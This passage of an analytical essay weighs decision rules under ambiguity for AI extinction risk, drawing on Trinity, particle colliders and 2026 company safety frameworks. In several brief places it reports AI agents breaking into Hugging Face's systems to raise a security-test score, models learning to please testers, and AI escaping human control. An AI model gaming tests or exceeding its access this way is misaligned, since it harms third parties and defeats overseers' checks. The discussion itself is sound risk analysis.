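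An ambiguity-averse donor has no particular preference for preventing disasters over making triumphs more likely, and she is indifferent if both programmes are equally ambiguous. Risk aversion favours preventing the disaster, so a donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity has conflicting reasons.

The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on what is uncertain about the work. Suppose a donor can either do 1 unit of good now or try to prevent an extinction that would destroy a future worth 100. If her money would certainly prevent extinction but may turn out to be unnecessary, giving it guarantees the 100, while spending it on something else could result in only 1. Ambiguity aversion then favours prevention. It favours the sure unit of good if the money is necessary but may not be enough, because giving it could achieve nothing. Most research on AI safety looks more like the second case.

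Buchak's analysis also gives a reason to split money between charities. Suppose one charity succeeds only if a certain theory is true, and another succeeds only if it is false. Each $100 donation adds 2 units if the charity succeeds and 1 if it doesn't, and the theory's probability could be 25% or 75%. Giving $200 to either charity adds between 2.5 and 3.5 units in expectation. Giving $100 to each adds exactly 3, whatever the probability. A government could, for the same reason, fund two approaches to AI safety that make opposite assumptions about how advanced systems will work.

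### Robustness and climate policy

Policy analysts have used ranges of this kind for decades. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines Robust Decision Making, a set of methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and look for a policy with small regret across most of the results. In an early application, Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes with a mix of taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The mix did better when, for example, people could learn about new technology by adopting it.

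Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties. One is that the method may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. To say that a policy does well in "most" futures, an analyst has to count futures, and counting them equally is much like giving them equal probabilities. In the common bet, going ahead gives at least 2 over 84% of the range from 1% to 95%. But if we measure the range on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1% to 10% equals the distance from 10% to 100%, the share is 96%.

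The other difficulty is justifying why anyone should settle for an acceptable result. Someone who cares about robustness could instead choose the policy that is best in the most futures, which is close to a rule the engineer Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Lempert and colleagues don't specify what counts as a small regret, so decision-makers have to set the threshold themselves. In the common bet, raising that threshold from 1 to 2 reverses the decision.

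Climate policy offers an example of a regret rule applied to better models. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, put together 100 models of the climate and economy from published research. They found the best policy under each model, then tested each policy under every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every model.

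The reason is that emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and up to 15 times as much in the worst case. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Minimising average regret also leads to ending emissions in 2050. That is odd, because it should rank policies the same way as maximising average welfare if both use the same units and weights. So some of the 30-year difference must come from how the study measured regret or from its limited list of policies, not from aversion to regret.

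The result doesn't automatically carry over to AI. In the common bet, the larger mistake is to refuse a safe and very beneficial technology, so minimax regret favours going ahead. If extinction is worth −100 instead of 0, a government that goes ahead at a 95% risk has a regret of 95.5, and the rule favours the status quo. Climate researchers can at least use evidence on temperatures, harvests and growth to argue about which mistake is worse. For AI, the answer depends mainly on how bad extinction would be and how good success would be, and no rule for ambiguity can settle those values.

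### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to maxmin is that the range of probabilities is arbitrary. A thousand experts who say 1% have no effect on the decision if the government also includes one who says 95%. If it excludes that person, the decision may reverse. The government can't use past accuracy to decide whom to exclude, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Using a single probability is also arbitrary, and it hides the disagreement. But a government that uses 20% knows that a small error won't change its decision when its cutoff is 90%, while under maxmin the decision can depend on whether the highest estimate is 89% or 91%.

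Smooth ambiguity avoids this problem by giving extreme estimates less weight. But then the government has to say how plausible each estimate is, and people who couldn't agree on the probability of extinction are unlikely to agree on that.

A problem with minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose success is worth only 2. The largest regret is 0.9 for going ahead and 0.98 for the status quo, so the government goes ahead. Now add an expensive defence programme that is worth 1.2 if the risk is 95% and 0.5 if it is 1%. The largest regret rises to 1.1 for going ahead, stays at 0.98 for the status quo and is 1.48 for the programme. The government rejects the programme but switches from going ahead to the status quo. A defender of minimax regret can say that missing a good chance to protect people is a real loss, but it is hard to see why that loss should make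 the government abandon AI rather than start the programme.

Ambiguity-averse people may also turn down free information. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so going ahead is worth 5. Researchers offer a free test. If it works, safe systems pass and dangerous ones fail. But the results might be reversed, because dangerous systems may have learned to please the testers while safe ones make harmless mistakes. The chance of a reversal could be anything from 5% to 95%.

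Whether the system passes or fails, the risk could then be anything from 5% to 95%. Someone who uses maxmin would keep the status quo, worth 1, after either result, although she would have gone ahead without the test. Beforehand, she would expect the test to leave her 4 units of utility worse off, so she would rather not have it.

She could avoid this by choosing a plan in advance. A plan to go ahead regardless of the result is worth 5, however likely the test is to be reversed, so she can take the test and ignore it. But to follow the plan after seeing the result, she has to take a gamble that now looks worse to her than the status quo. More practically, she should ask for better tests. If the researchers first tried their test on systems they knew to be dangerous, they could find out how often it gives reversed results, which would narrow the range.

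Another worry is paralysis. Some theorists avoid choosing a weight for the worst case by permitting any option that is best under at least one admissible probability. If the admissible probabilities of extinction range from 1% to 95%, this rule permits both going ahead and keeping the status quo, so it gives no guidance. Maxmin gives an answer, but it can lead a government to reject every new technology that someone thinks might be disastrous.

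The best reply is often to look for another option. Suppose a government could also build the AI after two years of safety work. The delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, and the work either halves the risk or leaves it unchanged.

| Option | Risk is 1%, work halves it | Risk is 95%, work halves it | Risk is 95%, work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build now | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
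| Build in two years | 9.45 | 4.75 | 0 |

The largest regret is 8.9 for the status quo, 4.25 for building now and 1 for building in two years, so minimax regret favours waiting. Maxmin still favours the status quo because waiting scores zero in the last column. But if the government could cancel the launch when the safety work fails, and the work cost nothing, that zero would become a 1. Waiting would then be at least as good as the status quo in every column. This requires the government to be able to tell when the safety work has failed, even if the system passes its tests.

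## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders: small risks calculated from theory

Physicists have twice had to work out whether an experiment might destroy the world. They calculated from well-tested theories, which nobody has for advanced AI, and estimated risks far below 1%. It is still hard to say how small the risks were, or who decided they were small enough.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

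In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough, fusion might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out such a reaction.

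Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, made the first estimates and found that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air and escape.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, and they found it disquietingly low at around 100 billion degrees. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have had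 to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fuel with perfect efficiency, and the core of the first bomb weighed about six kilograms. Yiu (2020) notes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees. Even at 11 billion degrees, fusion would return only a thousandth of the energy lost.

The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, though they couldn't exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

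The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place on 16 July 1945, before the report containing that warning, which Batzel (1975) dates to August 1946 in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. People often tell the story in the reverse order. The decision to go ahead therefore rested on earlier calculations. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that these had settled the matter and that he was completely certain before the test. He said his only worry that morning was that a part he had helped design might not work. But he was remembering this 46 years later, and soon after the war Time reported him making a weaker claim to a Senate committee, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

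Later work supports him. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1975 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, about 18,000 times the size of Trinity, with fusion rates deliberately set far too high. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

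### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number from this episode, about three in a million, is a limit on acceptable risk. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. According to the passage Yiu quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been above this limit, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

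The evidence for this limit is poor. Buck wrote 14 years after the test and paraphrased Compton on this point instead of quoting him. In a statement that CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) takes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Compton asked for a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs couldn't explode the air or the sea, but gave no number. The Konopinski report doesn't contain a probability either, only rates of energy gain and loss. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

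Horgan also misquotes the figure of three in a million as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a 2025 newspaper report, repeats the mistake. It seems safest to treat three in a million as an example of a possible limit, and to leave open whether anyone ever applied it.

Bethe also objected to giving any probability, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, but a degree of belief measures what a person knows. In 1942, a physicist who hadn't yet done the calculation could reasonably have given ignition a chance above zero, which made the calculation worth doing.

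Taken at face value, the limit is very strict by the standards of the common bet. A risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Someone who maximises expected utility would have that cutoff in the common bet only if they valued extinction at about minus three million.

### Why physicists thought colliders were safe

Particle accelerators raised the question again because they smash particles together at very high energies. Critics feared three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It might create a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. Or it might make a black hole that swallowed the earth.

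The main reply to fears about particle colliders was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the earth, the moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce. The moon still exists, so such collisions are probably harmless.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a complication in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through. A head-on collision in an accelerator can leave something nearly at rest, with more time to do damage. So the physicists who assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets produced there would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them,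 and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this the physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. Even if such disasters were common, the only people around to ask the question would be those whose planet had survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by using evidence on when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

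For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a case with three layers:

1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have left charged black holes stuck inside the earth long ago, and it has survived.
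3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap the ones that cosmic rays make. Astronomers can see that these stars live much longer than that.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not give a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, reports that in a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40.

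### The chance that the argument is wrong

No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it has one, the chance of disaster is still only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times higher than reported, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

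The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Bomb designers at Los Alamos made a serious error in 1954, nine years after Trinity, when their model of the Castle Bravo test left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but the test yielded 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

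The correction depends heavily on the last number in the formula, as the table shows.

| Case | Risk if sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| A flaw would rarely matter | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Two independent arguments, which must both fail | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
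| A high estimate to start with | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10.04% |

Critics of the collider could say that if the safety argument is flawed, nobody knows the risk, so it might be large. Defenders could reply that most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the collider dangerous. An error in the black hole calculation, for example, wouldn't create black holes. The defenders' case seems stronger, but showing that most mistakes are harmless isn't enough to support a claim that the risk is one in a billion.

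Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of killing everyone then had to be below 1.5 in 10 million, 20 times stricter than the limit attributed to Compton. If the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought the risk might be that low. They also thought someone should argue for this before CERN relied on it, but CERN went ahead anyway.

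One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. They accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even a 10% chance that they are right raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

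### A fixed limit on risk

Compton's story suggests a simple rule of refusing any action whose chance of causing extinction is above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. Below the limit, people can weigh pros and cons as usual. The rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on how good utopia would be. Different assumptions about utopia's value moved the cutoff in the common bet from 33% to 99%.

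But the rule is too cautious. With a limit of three in a million, a government must refuse a risk of four in a million even if success would be worth a billion times the status quo. The rule also leaves out the risks of doing nothing. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from other causes, and AI would remove that risk but add a 1% risk of its own, the limit still forbids the AI. A defender can say that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, but few people would think it 20 times worse when everyone dies either way.

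In both cases, it is unclear how the benefits affected the level of risk people accepted. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason to take risks in 1942, but Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and there is no sign that anyone lowered the acceptable risk as a result. The collider's benefit was knowledge, most of which would still have been available after a few more years of checking.

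The way these risks were accepted was no better. If Compton did set a limit on the risk, he set it alone and in secret, for a test that he didn't run. CERN at least published its safety case, so outsiders could look for mistakes, but people outside physics had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

It also matters whether a limit on risk applies to each release or to all of them together. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. If every company accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. This is less of a problem for bombs, because if one explosion can't ignite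 the air, an identical one can't either, and the risk doesn't build up with each test. But a new AI model may be able to do things that the last one couldn't, so one safe release doesn't show that the next will be safe.

### GPT-4 and the Compton constant

Häggström thinks OpenAI repeated the Trinity decision when it released GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of the Konopinski report.

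The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Konopinski report came out after Trinity, so nobody ignored its warning, and scientists routinely end their papers by calling for further research. The more important similarity is that in both cases a small group went ahead without data it wanted and without asking the people it put at risk. But the physicists knew from theory which quantities mattered, so they could assume the worst about each one and still get a reassuring answer, whereas OpenAI had only the results of its tests on one model.

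In 2025 Tegmark, who had found the gap in the collider argument 20 years earlier, and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies should calculate the "Compton constant", which they defined as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said it wasn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he puts the danger at 90% and hopes a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure to act.

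Asking companies to publish their reasoning is a good idea even if the number is unreliable, because outsiders can then look for flaws, as Tegmark did with the collider. But the name "Compton constant" is misleading. Compton's figure was a limit on acceptable risk, while the Compton constant is an estimate of the probability of losing control and doesn't set a limit. It also varies with the system and with what people do to control it, and losing control doesn't always mean extinction.

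For now, no theory lets us calculate the risk from AI. We have no equations for an AI's goals like those for energy in hot air, and nothing has tested the danger from AI for billions of years, as cosmic rays have for colliders. Estimates therefore rely on expert judgement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, over 33,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes a figure that high, and it can lower an extreme one. For example, if an argument for a 99% risk has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10% if it were wrong, the total risk is 81%.

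The correction matters most if a company claims that its system is safe. Suppose the company calculates a risk of one in a million, but its argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 1%. For the overall risk to be below three in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be under 2 in 100,000, which is lower than the error rate of published science. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would be enough. But arguments about AI are unlikely to be independent if they all rely on tests that the system could learn to pass.

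A strict limit therefore works as a ban until someone makes a much better safety case. Häggström would accept that, since he thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before they deploy a system. Others will say that no new technology could meet such a standard. A government could write a looser limit into law, but it would still need a way to estimate the risk. AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by setting thresholds for what their systems can do, which they can at least try to measure.

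## How AI companies decided whether to proceed in 2026

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their systems become more dangerous. A company names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or doing AI research without human help, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models for these abilities and adds safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The safeguards might be filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to wait.

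A company can do all this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it still accepts some risk of one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe without safeguards. The tests catch nine in ten such models, and the safeguards work on nine in ten of those caught. The total risk is 1.9%, slightly more than half of it from models that the tests miss. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, the risk is 5.5%. The company could follow its framework perfectly in both cases and not know which risk it was taking.

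In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. They treat a model's abilities as a source of risk, which needs to be combined with evidence about who might misuse the model and how much harm would follow. A test score alone therefore can't show whether a risk is below a given cutoff.

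### Benefits and rivals in the frameworks

Benefits play little part in the thresholds. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would apply even to a model that could cure cancer. Meta was more open about the trade-off. When it introduced its *Frontier AI Framework* in 2025, it said it would consider benefits as well as risks.

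All four companies consider what others do. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's strictest threshold covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model may fall below it if other tools already make the same harm possible.

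In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

These allowances let an AI company lower its standard when a rival does, unlike the fixed limit attributed to Compton. In Buck's telling, Compton would have stopped at a risk of three in a million regardless of what the Germans were doing.

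### Why cost-benefit analysis fits badly

A company could instead add up the harms and benefits of each release. Whether it should try depends partly on what "risk" means. In the April review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare two international standards. One defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The other, written for product safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because protecting human life is the main aim for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They also point to a lack of stable scientific consensus, which makes any estimate of the harms hard to defend.

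A larger problem is that most of the harm from a company's decision would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a release would earn a company $100 billion but carries a 0.1% risk of killing everyone. At Jones's $10 million per life, the expected loss to 8.3 billion people is $83 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most that much money, so their expected financial loss is $1 billion. The owners therefore have a strong financial reason to proceed, even though everyone else would be much worse off in expectation unless the release brought the public more than $83 trillion in benefits. The $10 million figure comes from the United States and is too high for most of the world, but a figure one tenth as large would lead to the same conclusion.

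The public calculation isn't much use either, because experts' estimates of the risk vary so widely that an analyst can pick one to justify almost any decision. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 10% raises the expected loss from $83 trillion to $8.3 quadrillion, about 70 times the world's yearly output.

Robust methods like those used in climate policy don't need a single estimate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a similar approach. It recommends preparing now to slow AI development, including by specifying when automated AI research would pose severe risks, though it is unclear whether a slowdown will be necessary. Preparing does little harm if the danger turns out to be small. But a company with a finished model must either release it or hold it back. Both could go badly wrong, so the company may have no low-regret option.

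Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all require firm guarantees against some unacceptable events and estimate probabilities for the rest. For example, an engineer might have to show that no single failure can kill anyone. AI developers can't yet offer guarantees like this because they train their systems on data instead of designing each part, and they don't fully understand the result.

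### Anthropic's six-week delay

Several events in 2026 pushed the companies towards slowing down. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The same month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training after its AI agents, trying to score higher on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

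In his September essay, Amodei gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented.

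On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

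Anthropic postponed one training run, but its researchers kept working, and the delay will probably do little to slow AI overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished another model and would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, somebody at the company would probably expose it, since it was announced so publicly.

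A delay this short is easy to justify by expected utility. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all deaths, and that the delay postpones it by two and a half days. About 425,000 more people would die, or 0.005% of everyone alive. Counting only existing people's lives, the delay is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 20,000.

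Waiting might also let a rival launch first. Suppose Anthropic thinks a rival's launch would carry an extinction risk ten percentage points higher than its own, and that waiting six weeks raises the chance of the rival launching first by five points. The delay then adds half a point to the extinction risk, about a hundred times the effect of the extra deaths. To justify waiting, Anthropic would need to expect its safety work to reduce the risk by more than half a point, which is still a modest amount if the risk is anywhere near 10%.

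Most decision rules would approve a short delay on these figures, so we can infer little from it about which rule Anthropic follows. Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether are more informative. In his November essay, he called a halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely. He seems to be weighing expected utility, taking rivals into account, with a limit on acceptable risk that he doesn't state.

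He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's models to estimate how much time these waits would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
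|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even a 60-day wait would therefore gain only about a third of a year, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is unfair to a measure Amodei called a small first step, but the numbers support the complaint that it is very small.

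### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people. They wrote that smarter AI would help cure diseases and strengthen national security, and that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could therefore loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

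Altman and Brockman also said they would rather have no superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it, a line Faisal (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This only ranks two outcomes. Even someone who takes the common bet at a 90% risk of extinction prefers the status quo to extinction. The essay gives no figure for the chance of losing control that OpenAI would accept, so we can't tell from it how cautious the company is. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

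A more charitable reading is that the limits are a response to ambiguity. People have some evidence about systems slightly more capable than today's but almost none about far more capable ones, so the range of plausible risks widens as capability increases. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility could therefore approve a small increase in capability and refuse a large one, even if her best guess of the risk were the same for both. Small steps also let people learn from each system before building the next, which has value under expected utility too. But both arguments fail if a step that looks small turns out to be large, so the limits need a good measure of capability.

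A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested an industry-wide limit, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He wanted to base it on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

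Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they helped competitors see where it stood. He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he objected that the loss covers only pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Models learn to solve science problems and write code partly in a later stage called reinforcement learning, so the loss misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

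Kaplan's objection is serious, because a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more dangerous. Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine where to set the limit, which depends on the chance of a catastrophe at each level and how much risk is acceptable.

### If a rival will launch anyway

In the common bet so far, a developer that holds back gets the status quo, but a company in a race may not have that option. Suppose it is sure that it could launch AI first with a 20% risk of extinction and that, if it holds back, a rival will launch with a 30% risk. Launching scores 8 and holding back scores 7. The status quo's score of 1 is irrelevant because neither choice leads to it. The company should launch whenever its own risk is lower than its rival's, however good success or bad extinction would be. Buchak's rule gives the same result, since a risk-averse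 person also prefers an 80% chance of success to a 70% chance.

This can make even a very cautious company launch. If extinction is worth −100, the cutoff in the common bet is only 8%. Launching at a 20% risk scores −12, but the rival's launch scores −23. Holding back becomes more attractive if there is some chance that nobody will launch, so this company should launch only if it is more than 54% sure that the rival will.

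A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used the same reasoning to defend Anthropic. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. This argument depends entirely on the gap between those two figures, which a company is badly placed to judge, since people tend to join a company because they trust its leaders more than its rivals' leaders.

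Each company can reason this way. If two companies both put their own risk at 20% and the other's at 30%, at least one of them is wrong. If the true risk is 25% for both, it makes no difference who launches first. Hurrying to be first may also be why the risk is so high. Suppose it would be only 10% if both took more time. The table shows the scores as one company sees them, assuming that each is equally likely to launch first if they make the same choice.

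| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 9 | 7 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 7.5 |

The company should match its rival's choice to rush or wait. Given these scores, it should wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will wait. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

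The choice between rushing and waiting becomes a prisoner's dilemma if launching first brings a company a large enough private reward. Suppose launching first and surviving is worth an extra 4 to the company in money and power. If the rival waits, the company now scores 11.2 by rushing and 10.8 by waiting. If the rival rushes, it scores 9.1 by rushing and 7 by waiting. The company will therefore rush whatever its rival does, although both companies would be better off if both waited.

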